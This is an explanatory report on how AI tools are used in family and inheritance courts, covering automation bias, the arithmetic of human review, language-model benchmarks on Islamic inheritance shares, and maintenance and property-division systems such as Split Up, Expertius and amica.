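# AI tools in family and inheritance courts: accuracy, human review and automation bias

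## Where AI enters family and inheritance cases, and what automation bias is

Family courts end marriages and divide the couple's property. They set maintenance, the regular payments one former partner makes to support the other or a child. They also decide where a child lives and how much time the child spends with each parent. In child protection cases, they decide whether the state may supervise a family or remove a child. When somebody dies, the estate often goes through probate, the court process that validates a will and supervises the transfer of property. If there is no will, statute or religious law determines the heirs and their shares.

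Judges in these courts, and the clerks, social workers and lawyers who prepare cases for them, now use software for parts of this work. Some of these tools are calculators that follow fixed rules, but a growing share use artificial intelligence (AI) to write text or estimate danger from past cases. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person checks the machine's output before it takes effect and can change or reject it. CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's advisory body on court efficiency, wrote in its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) that it knew of no fully automated decisions without human supervision. The quality of outcomes therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often the reviewer notices.

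### Questions a reviewer can recompute, and questions nobody can

Suppose a statute gives a widow half of her husband's estate and splits the rest equally among his children. If there are three children, each receives a sixth, or 100,000 from an estate of 600,000. Anyone with the statute and the list of heirs can repeat the calculation to check the software's answer.

Judges have discretion in deciding which parent a seven-year-old should live with. The law typically requires them to consider the child's best interests and lists relevant factors, but it does not set the weight of each one. Two careful judges can therefore read the same file and disagree without either having made a mistake. A reviewer cannot check a tool's recommendation on such a question by recalculating it, but she can check whether it used the right facts and whether the reasoning holds. For that she needs an explanation,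 meaning an account of why the tool gave a particular output, in a form that the judge and the parties can test.

Most cases involve both calculation and fact-finding. Applying a maintenance formula is arithmetic, but somebody first has to decide what a self-employed father really earns. Before dividing an estate, the court may have to settle a dispute over whether a child is an heir. A reviewer who recomputes the answer from the tool's inputs will confirm the arithmetic but miss any error in those inputs.

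A risk score is a number or level, computed from recorded facts, that estimates how likely a harm is. Later events can in principle show whether the prediction was right, but the court can't know this at the hearing, and if it removes the child, nobody learns what would have happened at home. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British research charity, Sargeant (2026) says that legal data in general rarely contains "ground truth", an independent record of the right answer against which anyone could score a tool.

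### Where the software comes in

| Point in the case | What the software does | Who works with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intake and triage | Answers first questions, sorts applications, flags danger | The public, court clerks, child protection staff |
| Records and evidence | Transcribes meetings and hearings, summarises files, builds chronologies | Social workers, experts, lawyers, judges |
| Calculation | Works out estate shares, maintenance or a proposed property split | Separating couples, lawyers, financial experts, judges |
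| Legal research | Finds statutes and earlier decisions | Lawyers, judges and their assistants |
| Drafting | Produces statements, proposed orders and judgments | Parties, lawyers, judges |

Triage here means sorting cases by urgency or risk to decide how the court or agency will handle each one.

AI often enters a case through someone other than the judge. Social workers in England use it to record and transcribe their meetings, and The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) points out that nobody keeps the original audio. In Solicitors Journal's *AI and the future of family law*, a divorce solicitor describes software that summarises financial disclosure and warns that it misreads nuance in discretionary areas of law. A sentence from an AI-generated summary can pass into a social worker's report, then a lawyer's argument and then a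 judgment, and the judge may not know that software wrote it. Sargeant notes that studies of single tools capture this cumulative effect poorly.

Much of the newer software is built on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. These models produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. They can hallucinate, which means stating something false as fact, such as citing a court case that does not exist. The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the developer gives the model passages from a chosen set of documents and tells it to answer from them. According to Sargeant, this reduces hallucination but cannot eliminate it. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *AI in courts and tribunals* cites hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent for specialised legal products. Those figures show that connecting a model to a legal database did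 not prevent hallucination, but they come from an earlier generation of tools and are weak evidence of the rate today.

A rule-based calculator is easier to review than a language model, because a person can follow each "if-then" step from the input to the result. With a language model, the reviewer mostly has just the finished text, and fluent text reads much the same whether it is right or wrong.

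### How far courts have adopted AI

No survey measures AI use among family or probate judges in particular, so these figures come from courts in general. In the most careful American survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 502 federal judges in late 2025 and received 112 replies. Just over 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. The main use was legal research. Judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. Federal judges also hear very few divorce or probate cases, which in the United States belong to state courts.

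The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) covers those state courts with a survey of 116 judges and court staff. Just over 10% said their court had built AI tools into its operations, another 17% expected it to within a year, and more than 70% reported no such plans. Yet an overwhelming majority already used AI in some way in their own work, mostly public products such as ChatGPT. The sample is small, and the institute belongs to a company that sells AI to courts. In the 2025 edition, 17% of respondents said their court was using generative AI, but the question and the respondents were different, so the lower figure in 2026 does not show that use fell.

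A court can hardly set up a review of an AI tool it doesn't know its staff are using, so the gap between official adoption and actual use matters. The Thomson Reuters Institute found that 39% of respondents worked in courts that provide AI training. UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) reports a 2023 international survey in which 44% of judicial operators used AI tools for work and 9% worked in organisations that had issued guidelines or offered training.

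Britain has gone further in officially providing tools. Judges in England and Wales have had Copilot Chat on their own platform since April 2025. Sargeant counted 45 AI tools in or near the UK justice system, 27 of them live and six in family law. CEPEJ's register, which covers mainly Europe, lists 176 court technology tools, 51 of them added in 2025. Of the tools added that year, 33 support decisions in some way, for example by summarising texts or extracting facts from applications. CEPEJ also found that countries have no systematic way of collecting data on how the tools affect courts.

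### Why courts want these tools

The case for AI tools starts with court delays and staff shortages. Sargeant describes backlogs that cause significant delays in England and Wales, and legal aid and advice services that are short of capacity. A faster hearing is a real gain for a parent waiting to learn when she will next see her child. The situation in the United States is more mixed. About a quarter of the Thomson Reuters Institute's respondents reported growing backlogs and a similar share reported shrinking ones, though 59% had seen staff shortages in the past year. One judge who no longer had a clerk "due to funding issues" told the institute about using AI to transcribe hearings and compare the material with case law. That use is understandable, but the judge no longer has a clerk who might catch the tool's mistakes.

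Many people come to these courts without a lawyer. A chatbot that explains a form in plain words, at any hour and in the reader's own language, may help someone who would otherwise get no help. But it can also mislead them. According to Sargeant, by May 2026 there were 64 recorded UK cases of poor use of language models, some with fabricated legal references, and 37 of them arose from people representing themselves.

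Human decisions are also inconsistent. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, lists greater consistency among the benefits AI can offer judges. Cary Coglianese, a law professor interviewed in *AI in the Courts* (2024), argued that a tool should be compared with the status quo, because people are prone to bias and error too. This seems right as far as it goes, and it rules out rejecting a tool merely because it sometimes fails. But a consistent tool can still be inaccurate, and a calculator that always leaves out the same kind of income repeats the mistake in every case it affects, while a careless judge makes it in one. The comparison also has to cover the tool and its reviewer together, since no court proposes to run the tool alone.

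### What automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it left out, when other available information should have led to a different decision. In one form, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a maintenance calculator might count a bonus twice, and the judge might adopt the figure even though the payslips in the file show the mistake. In the other form, a person overlooks something because the tool did not flag it. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, says in Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that he has AI build a timeline from the court filings before a hearing, and he stresses that he also does his own preparation. If a family judge relied on a timeline like that and it left out an earlier application for a protection order, it would still look complete. She would have to go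 back to the file to find the omission, which is the work the timeline was meant to save.

Under this definition, accepting a wrong output is automation bias only if other information available to the reviewer could have exposed the error. Otherwise, the fault lies with the tool. Frequent agreement does not prove bias, since reviewers should usually agree with a tool that is usually right. Showing bias requires examining cases in which the tool was wrong and the reviewer had the means to know it.

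Anchoring differs from automation bias, though the two often occur together. It is the influence of a first figure or draft on a person's later judgment. If software proposes maintenance of 1,400 a month, a judge might think this too high and award 1,200, when she would have awarded 900 on the same evidence without seeing a figure. Her decision is an override, meaning that a reviewer departed from the tool's recommendation, but the recommendation still influenced her award. Counting overrides would miss that influence. Anchoring can also happen without a machine, for example when the other side makes an opening demand. Rodriguez sometimes has AI draft a ruling, but only after he has decided the case, which at least keeps the draft from shaping the result.

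People also make the opposite mistake and ignore a tool's good advice. For example, a social worker might dismiss a correct warning because the home visit went pleasantly, leaving the child at risk. Experiments have found both errors, and training people to distrust a tool may reduce automation bias but lead them to ignore more good advice.

Some judges guard against bad advice from AI by limiting what they ask it. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes interviews with 13 American judges, several of whom treat AI like an intern and delegate only questions whose general answer they already know. This works for points of law in a familiar field but helps less with the facts of a new case, which the judge doesn't know until she has read the file.

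### When review makes things worse

An invented example shows how these faults combine. A tool handles 1,000 estates, each with one correct answer, and gets 10% of them wrong. Reviewers check every output and wrongly override 5% of the 900 correct ones, which adds 45 errors. The final error count is those 45 plus however many of the tool's 100 errors the reviewers fail to correct.

| | Tool alone | Reviewers catch 60% of errors | Reviewers catch 20% of errors |
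|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errors that remain | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers spoil | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong results in total | 100 | 85 | 125 |
| Final error rate | 10% | 8.5% | 12.5% |

The court makes somewhat fewer errors than the tool alone when its reviewers are more alert, but it makes more errors when they are less alert, and it also has to pay for the review. The final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *w* is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. Review lowers the error rate only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, which in the example means that reviewers have to catch more than 45% of the errors.

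It is harder for human review to improve on a more accurate tool. If the tool's error rate falls to 2% but reviewers still wrongly override 5% of its correct outputs, then in 1,000 cases they turn 49 of the 980 correct results into errors. Even if they caught all 20 of the tool's errors, the final error rate would be 4.9%, more than double the tool's own. Reviewers might interfere less with a tool they had learned to trust, but that trust could also lead them to catch fewer of its errors.

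These calculations treat all errors as equal, but a family court would accept many small miscalculations to avoid sending one child to a dangerous home. They also omit how often the court would err without the tool. If unaided officials got 15% of estates wrong, an error rate of 12.5% would be an improvement. Nobody can fill in the table for a discretionary question, because nobody can sort the outputs into right and wrong. Where the answers can be checked, a court could measure both *c* and *w*, for instance by planting known errors in a sample of files. Sargeant found no evaluation of a tool in use in the UK that examined whether human oversight works.

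## Calculating Islamic inheritance shares with language models

A reviewer can recompute nearly all of an Islamic inheritance division. The Qur'an sets many of the shares as fractions, and jurists have worked out rules for combinations of relatives that it does not mention. Courts in many Muslim-majority countries divide estates by these rules or by statutes based on them. Once everyone agrees on which relatives survived and which school of law applies, there is one right answer. Researchers have therefore been able to count how often language models get the division wrong, which is unusual for a legal tool.

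### How the division works

After debts and valid bequests come out of the estate, the calculation has four steps:

1. List the surviving relatives who might inherit, and how many there are of each kind.
2. Remove anyone whom a nearer relative excludes. The Arabic term is *hajb*, or blocking. A son, for example, blocks the dead person's brothers and uncles.
3. Give each fixed-share heir the prescribed fraction. Some relatives, such as sons, are residuary heirs, who take whatever remains.
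4. Add up the fractions. If they come to more than the whole estate, reduce them all in proportion (*'awl*). If they come to less and there is no residuary heir, return the surplus to the fixed-share heirs in proportion (*radd*). A husband or wife does not share in this surplus.

Suppose a man leaves a wife, two daughters, a father and a mother, and an estate of 270,000. The wife is entitled to 1/8 because he had children, the daughters to 2/3 between them, and each parent to 1/6. In 24ths, these shares are 3 + 16 + 4 + 4 = 27, which is more than the whole estate. *'Awl* resolves this by dividing the estate into 27 parts of 10,000 each instead of 24.

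| Heir | Prescribed share | Amount without the correction | Corrected share | Correct amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | 1/8 | 33,750 | 3/27 | 30,000 |
| Two daughters together | 2/3 | 180,000 | 16/27 | 160,000 |
| Father | 1/6 | 45,000 | 4/27 | 40,000 |
| Mother | 1/6 | 45,000 | 4/27 | 40,000 |
| Total | 27/24 | 303,750 | 27/27 | 270,000 |

A model that skips the last step will answer that the wife gets 33,750. That figure looks plausible on its own because it is exactly one eighth of the estate. If the official asks for the full division, the mistake is easy to spot because the amounts add up to more than the estate. But a model could also give the father only the 11,250 left after the other shares. The amounts would then add up to exactly 270,000, so checking the total would not reveal that the father receives 28,750 too little.

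*Radd*, by contrast, increases the heirs' shares when they add up to less than the whole estate. If a man leaves only a mother (1/6) and a daughter (1/2), a third of the estate is left over. It is divided between them in the ratio of their shares, 1 to 3, so the mother ends up with 1/4 and the daughter with 3/4. From an estate of 240,000, they receive 60,000 and 180,000 instead of 40,000 and 120,000.

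If the father in the first family had died before his son, the fractions for the wife, the daughters and the mother would add up to 23/24, and the case would need *radd* instead of *'awl*. The wife would keep her eighth, 33,750, and the others would divide the rest. Her share would then be correct, although the same figure was wrong when the father was alive. The official cannot tell from the arithmetic whether the father survived his son.

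### Multiple-choice tests

The first large tests used exam questions. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025), by a team at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, gave seven models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in Arabic. The team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the questions from fatwas (scholars' answers to questions of religious law) on the website IslamWeb, and four experts in Islamic studies reviewed the results. Half were beginner questions, such as who inherits and what the basic share is. The advanced half involved more heirs, several generations and awkward fractions. Each question had six options, so guessing would score about 17%.

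| Model | All questions | Beginner | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 93.4% | 94.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 90.6% | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 74.0% | 86.8% | 61.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (Meta) | 48.8% | 57.8% | 39.8% |
| Fanar 7B | 48.1% | 60.4% | 35.8% |
| Mistral Saba | 44.5% | 58.6% | 30.4% |
| ALLaM 7B | 42.9% | 58.0% | 27.8% |

The top two are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Fanar, Mistral Saba and ALLaM did badly despite specialising in Arabic, though the test used small versions of Fanar and ALLaM. The models had probably seen IslamWeb, a public site, in training, which may have raised all the scores, including the low ones.

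In *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2025) tested language models on questions from the same source for QIAS 2025, a competition on Islamic inheritance and general Islamic knowledge. The wording of the prompt greatly affected some models' accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.5% when asked only for the letter of the answer and 70.1% when the prompt led it through the steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose only from 90.7% to 91.5%. A court that tests one version of a prompt and then lets its staff write their own may therefore get a different accuracy from the one it measured.

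On the competition's unseen test questions, o3 scored 88.4%, and two versions of Gemini 2.5 scored 88.1% and 87.9%. AlDahoul and Zaki then combined the three models' answers by majority vote, which raised accuracy to 92.7% and took third place. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, the majority would have been right about 96% of the time, so the models must have tended to fail on the same questions. This limits the use of one model to check another, because agreement on a wrong answer would falsely reassure a reviewer.

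These scores come from 2025 models, and developers have released stronger ones since, so they probably understate what the best current model can do. Progress has been less obvious among open models, which anyone can download and run. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic model family from Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and two companies, includes results on the QIAS 2025 inheritance questions. The best open model tested, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 54.6%. The larger Jais 2 model scored 89.1% on the developers' own questions about Islamic jurisprudence but only 39.1% on inheritance. So a model can know a lot about Islamic law and still be bad at dividing an estate, and an official who judged it by talking to it would probably not notice.

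Multiple-choice tests also somewhat overstate the models' ability, because an official doesn't have six options to choose from and a model can pick the right letter for the wrong reason. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* also asked for justifications, and experts examined 142 questions that all the low-scoring models had got wrong. They found misapplied rules and, among the open models, Qur'anic verses that don't exist. In one answer, LLaMA supported a wife's share with an invented verse, complete with a chapter and verse number. In another, ALLaM calculated a widow's eighth of 24,000 as 6,000 instead of 3,000. Any reader can catch the arithmetic error, but only someone who knows the Qur'an or looks up the verse can tell that it was invented.

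### Scoring every step

*MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 12,500 Arabic cases, without answer options, to test the whole calculation. The researchers generated the cases and shares with an online inheritance calculator and rewrote each case as an ordinary question. Two experts reviewed the output and added the reasoning a jurist would give. The researchers kept 500 cases for testing and used the rest for training. The set covers 36 kinds of heir, from a spouse to a cousin's son.

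They score answers with a metric called MIR-E, which has four parts:

MIR-E = 0.3 × heirs + 0.3 × shares + 0.1 × adjustment + 0.3 × final division

Each part is scored from 0 to 1. The heirs part measures whether the model found the right people, in the right numbers, after blocking. The shares part covers the fractions before any correction, and the adjustment part covers whether the model correctly chose *'awl*, *radd* or neither. A model gets the adjustment mark only if its heirs and shares are entirely right, because a model working from the wrong heirs can only make the correct choice by luck. This rule makes the metric reflect early errors that carry through to later steps.

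MIR-E accepts a share within 0.1 of the correct one, and the paper puts shares on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the tolerance is lenient. The division in the worked example that omitted *'awl* would lose only the adjustment mark and score 0.90, since 1/8 and 1/9 differ by just 0.014. If the evaluators measured the final division in percentage points, the tolerance would be strict and the same answer would score 0.60. Under either reading, MIR-E gives partial credit, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that the model divided 90% of the estates correctly.

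Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.901 on the test cases, and all five open models scored below 0.45. Gemini identified the heirs perfectly in 390 of the 500 cases. In 373 of those it also got the initial shares right, and in 372 of those 373 it also chose the right adjustment. At least 128 cases, or about one in four, therefore contained a mistake, although some of these mistakes may be harmless, because models sometimes replaced the name of an heir with a synonym.

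Of those 128 failures, 110 came from the list of heirs, 17 from the shares and one from the adjustment. Gemini nearly always decided correctly whether to apply *'awl* once it had identified the right heirs. The evidence on this is thin because the test set had just 39 *'awl* cases and five *radd* cases. A program that always answered "no adjustment" would have been right about that step in the other 456 of the 500 cases.

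### Leaving the arithmetic to a calculator

Bouchekif and colleagues took their correct answers from a rule-based calculator, so the calculation itself doesn't require a language model. But the calculator can't process a written account of a family. Somebody has to choose the relatives from its menus, and families describing their situation don't think in those categories. A developer can have the language model do everything, or use it only to extract the family facts for the calculator.

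QIAS 2026, the next round of the competition, replaced multiple choice with full solutions, so both approaches competed on one leaderboard. Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues (2026) won with a MIR-E score of 0.935, using the system described in *CVPD at QIAS 2026*. They used a calculator to prepare about 100,000 solved cases. For each new case, their software finds the most similar solved cases and gives them to a small open model as examples, a form of retrieval-augmented generation. The model still works out the shares itself. A final check includes testing whether the shares add up to within five percentage points of the whole estate. On its own, the same model had scored 0.347 on 200 practice cases. The practice and test cases differ, but the gap between the scores is too large for that difference to explain most of it.

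An entry by Muath Almansour, whose title describes it as "decoupling language extraction from mathematical logic", came second at 0.931. Omar Alkhamis, whose paper compares reasoning by language models with a hybrid that includes a rule-based solver, came third at 0.916. *QU-NLP at QIAS 2026* (2026) came fourth at 0.907, using a model of only four billion parameters that was trained further on 3,166 fatwas and then on inheritance cases. Models of that size can run on an office's own computers, which matters when the files contain private family information.

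The difference of 0.004 between first and second place is far too small to show that either design is more accurate. These scores also can't be compared directly with Gemini's 0.901, because Swaileh and colleagues describe MIR-E with different weights, for example by scoring blocked relatives separately.

The winners attributed 42% of their model's remaining errors to blocking across several generations, 31% to fractions, 18% to *'awl* and 9% to format. So in this competition, at least, about nine in ten of the remaining errors were in work that didn't need a language model. This matters for the choice of design because a correctly programmed calculator follows the inheritance rules every time, provided it has the right relatives.

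The extraction design is also much easier to review. The official gets a short list, such as "wife, two daughters, father, mother", and can check it against the civil register or with the family. She then only needs to trust the calculator, which she can test once on known cases. When the model does everything, she has to check a page of fluent reasoning for every estate.

The calculator can still be wrong. Because the answer key came from a calculator, any mistake in the calculator's rules would be marked correct unless the experts who reviewed the output noticed it. Nobody has shown that models extract facts well from real files. The questions in *MAWARITH* mostly read like lists of relatives, whereas a real file may include two marriages, a disputed adoption and a brother whom nobody has heard from in years. Bouchekif and colleagues even supplied the heirs as a separate list, because the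 weaker models often had trouble with the Arabic.

### Misread families and disputed rules

Arabic builds kinship terms by joining short words, and some models divide these terms in the wrong place. Bouchekif and colleagues describe a case with two full brothers, five full sisters, a paternal grandfather and four daughters of a son's son. Several models split the term for the last group in two, which added a living son to the list of heirs. With an estate of 270,000, the great-granddaughters should get 180,000, the grandfather 45,000 and the brothers and sisters 45,000 between them. If a son existed, he would block the siblings and the great-granddaughters and take 225,000. A calculator given the list with the added son would compute the shares for that list correctly, but they would be wrong for the actual family.

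Models can also make mistakes when a question names relatives who died before the deceased. One QIAS 2025 question, which AlDahoul and Zaki reproduce, concerns a man whose wife and two brothers died before him, so none of the three can inherit. A model that overlooks the order of deaths would give the dead wife a quarter of the estate.

Some models also mishandle relatives who inherit nothing but still change what others get. Bouchekif and colleagues give the case of a man who leaves a father, a mother and four half-sisters on his mother's side, along with some remoter relatives. The father blocks the half-sisters from inheriting, but their existence still cuts the mother's share from 1/3 to 1/6. Some models missed this and gave her 1/3, which with 270,000 to divide means 90,000 instead of 45,000. A calculator includes this rule but can apply it only if the half-sisters are on the list it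 receives. A model told to extract "the heirs" may well leave them out, so the developer's instruction has to ask for every surviving relative.

Even with a perfect list, the answer can depend on the school of law. *MAWARITH* follows the majority opinion among jurists throughout, but jurists disagree about how a grandfather shares with brothers and sisters. In the case of the great-granddaughters, a school that treats the grandfather like a father would exclude the siblings and give him 90,000, twice what he gets under the majority rule. Swaileh and colleagues acknowledge that their rules don't cover all the major Sunni schools or the variations in national civil codes. A tool that scores well on the majority rules could therefore be wrong every time a disputed combination comes up in a court that follows another school. This fault is easier to fix than a random error because the court can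 specify its rules in advance and test the tool on them.

*MAWARITH* also leaves out several hard situations, which its developers plan to add later, including an unborn child, a missing person and an heir who dies before the first estate is divided. Probate officials do meet these cases, but the published scores don't cover them.

### An official with twenty estates a day

If an official approves 20 divisions a day and the tool gets 90% of them right, two will be wrong on average, and only about one day in eight will have no errors. If the tool had Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate on the *MAWARITH* cases, about five of the 20 would contain a mistake. Real cases are presumably easier than a test set designed to include cousins and great-grandmothers, since most people leave a spouse, children or parents.

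Bouchekif and colleagues found that most models rarely included close relatives by mistake but often added distant ones who had no right to inherit. An official could therefore approve ordinary cases for weeks without finding a mistake, and stop checking closely before an unusual one arrives. It would make sense to base the level of review on which relatives are involved, not on how confident the text sounds. For example, the office could require a full manual check whenever the file mentions siblings, grandchildren or more distant relatives. It could do the same when two models disagree, but it should not relax its review when they agree.

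All these studies scored software on written questions. None measured how well officials catch the software's errors, so it is unknown whether human review helps with this task. The studies also don't show whether any court or religious authority already uses a language model to divide estates.

The official can check the model's answer by entering the family into a rule-based calculator and comparing the results. This takes a few minutes and would expose every error in the fractions, including the father's missing 28,750. But she has to take the list of relatives from the civil register or the family's documents, because a list copied from the model's answer would repeat any mistakes in it.

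## Software that computes maintenance and divides property

Judges usually have more discretion over maintenance and marital property than over fixed inheritance shares. In the early 1990s, researchers began building software for these discretionary decisions.

### Split Up and the judges of Melbourne

In November 1991, a judge of the Family Court of Australia asked two researchers in Victoria, John Zeleznikow and Andrew Stranieri, to model how the court divided property after a divorce. They hesitated because the Family Law Act left judges to decide how much weight to give each factor it listed. There is still no presumption of equal shares, according to Chambers and Partners' *Family Law 2025*. The researchers agreed to try modelling property division but left out decisions about children, because nobody had clearly defined a child's best interests and the experts they consulted couldn't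 list everything that might matter.

Zeleznikow and Stranieri's *Using soft computing to model discretionary decision-making in the Split Up system* describes the two steps Split Up followed. First, the system determined which assets the court could divide, using if-then rules that the researchers drew from interviews with an experienced legal aid lawyer. Then it predicted what percentage of those assets the husband would receive.

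For the second step, experts identified 94 relevant facts, which fed into three main factors: past contributions, future needs and the couple's wealth. *Knowledge Discovery for Decision Support in Law* (Stranieri and Zeleznikow, 2000) explains that a program would normally need tens of thousands of cases to learn patterns from so many facts. Stranieri and Zeleznikow had 103, so they broke the prediction into 35 smaller ones, such as how the spouses' contributions compared. Experts' rules handled 15 of these, and neural networks, which learn from examples how much weight to give each input, handled the other 20. The 103 cases came from a pool of 400 unreported judgments, many of which were unsuitable because they also decided custody.

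The final network chose among 13 possible percentages. On cases kept out of its training, it missed the judge's figure by three or more positions 3% of the time, and by two or more 12% of the time. Near the middle of the scale the positions were five percentage points apart, so a three-position error on assets of 600,000 would move 90,000 from one spouse to the other. Split Up was probably less accurate than these rates suggest. The researchers stopped training once large errors fell to 3%. They also reported each network's errors separately, which doesn't show how mistakes in the smaller predictions added up.

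The researchers also compared Split Up with eight lawyers on the same three cases. Its conclusions were sometimes "quite at odds" with those of lawyers, which the researchers attributed mostly to the small number of training cases. Three cases are far too few to show how often Split Up would disagree with lawyers.

Judges, registrars, mediators and lawyers tested the system, and most liked it, especially the chart of relevant factors. A later catalogue entry, IRCAI's *Split-Up*, presents it as an aid to judges, but neither of the builders' papers reports that the court adopted it for real decisions. *Can Artificial Intelligence And Online Dispute Resolution Enhance Efficiency And Effectiveness* (Zeleznikow, 2017) quotes two builders of sentencing software for criminal courts, who said that judges, lawyers and police had welcomed all their systems but that none was in use.

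### Explaining a percentage as an argument

A neural network's output comes without reasons, but Australian judges have to justify their decisions. Split Up's builders therefore attached an explanation to each prediction. They used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, in which an argument has a claim, the data behind it, a warrant that connects the data to the claim, and backing for the warrant, such as a statute or an earlier case.

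In one example, the claim is that the husband will probably receive 65% of the property. The data are that he contributed much more than his wife, that their future needs are similar and that the couple's wealth is average. The warrant is that courts reward past contributions and consider future needs if they are significant. The backing is a section of the Family Law Act and a precedent.

When a user doubts the 65% figure, the software first shows her the data. If she disputes that the husband contributed much more, it shows the argument for that claim, including the finding that both spouses contributed about equally to running the home. A wife who did nearly all the housework can see at once that this finding is wrong. A user who accepts the data but not the reasoning can ask for the warrant and then the backing.

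This is a good way to find a wrong fact, but it doesn't explain why the husband gets 65% rather than 75%. The network learned the weights behind that figure, and the same warrant and backing would fit either number. Zeleznikow and Stranieri call the explanation a rationalisation. They think judges also reach decisions for reasons they may not be able to state, then find a rule to justify them. Even if that is often true, a judge can change her figure if she finds that her reasons don't support it, whereas Split Up's explanation has no effect on its prediction.

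### Expertius: advice for new judges

The National Autonomous University of Mexico and the high court of the state of Tabasco developed Expertius to advise inexperienced judges and court clerks on maintenance cases. Its creator, Cáceres Nieto (2023), says in *La inteligencia artificial aplicada al Derecho como una nueva rama* that one of its aims was to make the court's decisions more uniform, because different judges, or the same judge at different times, could reach contradictory results in the same kind of case.

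The team analysed 433 case files, recording what each side claimed, the evidence for it and what the judge decided. They also interviewed judges about how they handled recurring problems. They turned the common patterns into templates and kept the unusual cases separately. The first version of Expertius therefore applied knowledge that people had extracted and written down, rather than using a neural network trained on case files like Split Up's.

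Expertius has three main parts. One guides the user through each stage of the case. Another asks the user to weigh the evidence, then works out which claims prevail. For example, a woman may produce a marriage certificate while the man denies that they are married. If he wins on that point, a claim that depends on the marriage fails and the remaining disputes no longer matter. The third part suggests an amount of maintenance based on the claimant's needs and the other person's means.

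This design leaves the judge to assess the evidence, so if she gives too much weight to a doubtful payslip, the program will carry her mistake into the amount it calculates. A new judge would benefit most from the advice, but she is also the least likely to notice when it is wrong. Cáceres Nieto calls Expertius a prototype, and his description includes no accuracy test or evidence that courts adopted it. A second version looks for patterns in how a group of judges weighs evidence, and he wants it to show how it reaches a result.

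### A Peruvian judge and ChatGPT

Many maintenance calculations are much simpler than anything Split Up did. One common method divides the cost of a child in proportion to the parents' incomes:

parent's share = child's monthly need × parent's income ÷ both parents' income

If a child needs 600 a month and the parents earn 3,000 and 1,000, their shares in proportion to income are 450 and 150. Parents argue about the figures for income and need, and are unlikely to dispute the calculation itself.

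| What the court finds | First parent pays | Second parent pays |
|---|---|---|
| Need of 600, incomes of 3,000 and 1,000 | 450 | 150 |
| The child really needs 900 | 675 | 225 |
| The first parent really earns 5,000 | 500 | 100 |
| The second parent could earn 2,000 | 360 | 240 |

In March 2023, a judge in the south of Lima used ChatGPT to help calculate child maintenance. A lower court had ordered an army lieutenant to pay 20% of his income for his one-year-old daughter, and he appealed, asking to pay 6.4%. In the appeal judgment, Juzgado Civil Transitorio de San Juan de Miraflores' *Sentencia de segunda instancia* (2023), the judge says he applied a "mathematical proportion" with ChatGPT's assistance. He doesn't give the prompt, so it is unclear whether he asked only for the arithmetic or also for a method.

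He did set out every step, so the answer is easy to check. The father's income was 3,659.62 soles a month and the mother's 1,025, and the child needed 1,000. In the judgment, the father's share is 78.10%, or 781 soles, and the mother's is 21.90%, or 219. The father's correct share is 78.12%, so his amount is 20 céntimos a month too low.

The judge's own findings mattered far more. The mother had listed expenses of 1,324 soles without proof, and he reduced them to 1,000 based on general experience. There was no evidence of her income, so he assumed that she could earn the minimum wage. The father's share would have been about 1,034 soles if the judge had accepted her list of expenses, or about 647 if he had instead decided that she could earn 2,000.

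The judge confirmed the 20% of the father's income already ordered, about 732 soles, rather than the calculated 781 soles, which he noted was close at 21.34%. With the mother's figure for expenses, the calculated amount would have been 28% of the father's income. The judge also considered the 1,140 soles that the father was paying for two other children, which the formula had ignored, and found that all three payments together stayed within the legal limit of 60% of income. If he had subtracted the 1,140 soles from the father's income first, the formula would have given 711 soles.

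Using ChatGPT did little harm here because the task was small and the judge showed the working. It was also of little benefit, since a calculator would have given a more accurate answer with no risk of hallucination.

### amica, for couples who agree

In Australia, separating couples can get a suggested property split without going to court by using amica, a website launched in 2020 with government funding by National Legal Aid, which represents the country's legal aid commissions. The site was still operating in October 2025, when The New Daily published *AI eases divorce pain*. It is meant for "relatively amicable" and uncomplicated separations, according to Legal Futures' *Australia uses AI to help separating couples split assets*.

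A short questionnaire first helps people decide whether amica suits them. One partner then invites the other, and each enters details of the relationship, property and children. amica's *A smart and simple way to separate* lists the factors its AI uses, including the length of the relationship, health, earnings, contributions such as childcare, and future needs. Legal Futures reports that the AI's suggestions draw on other couples' agreements and on how courts usually decide. The service's own description doesn't specify the kind of model or how often its suggestions match court decisions. It says only that family lawyers designed amica to be accurate, clear and fair.

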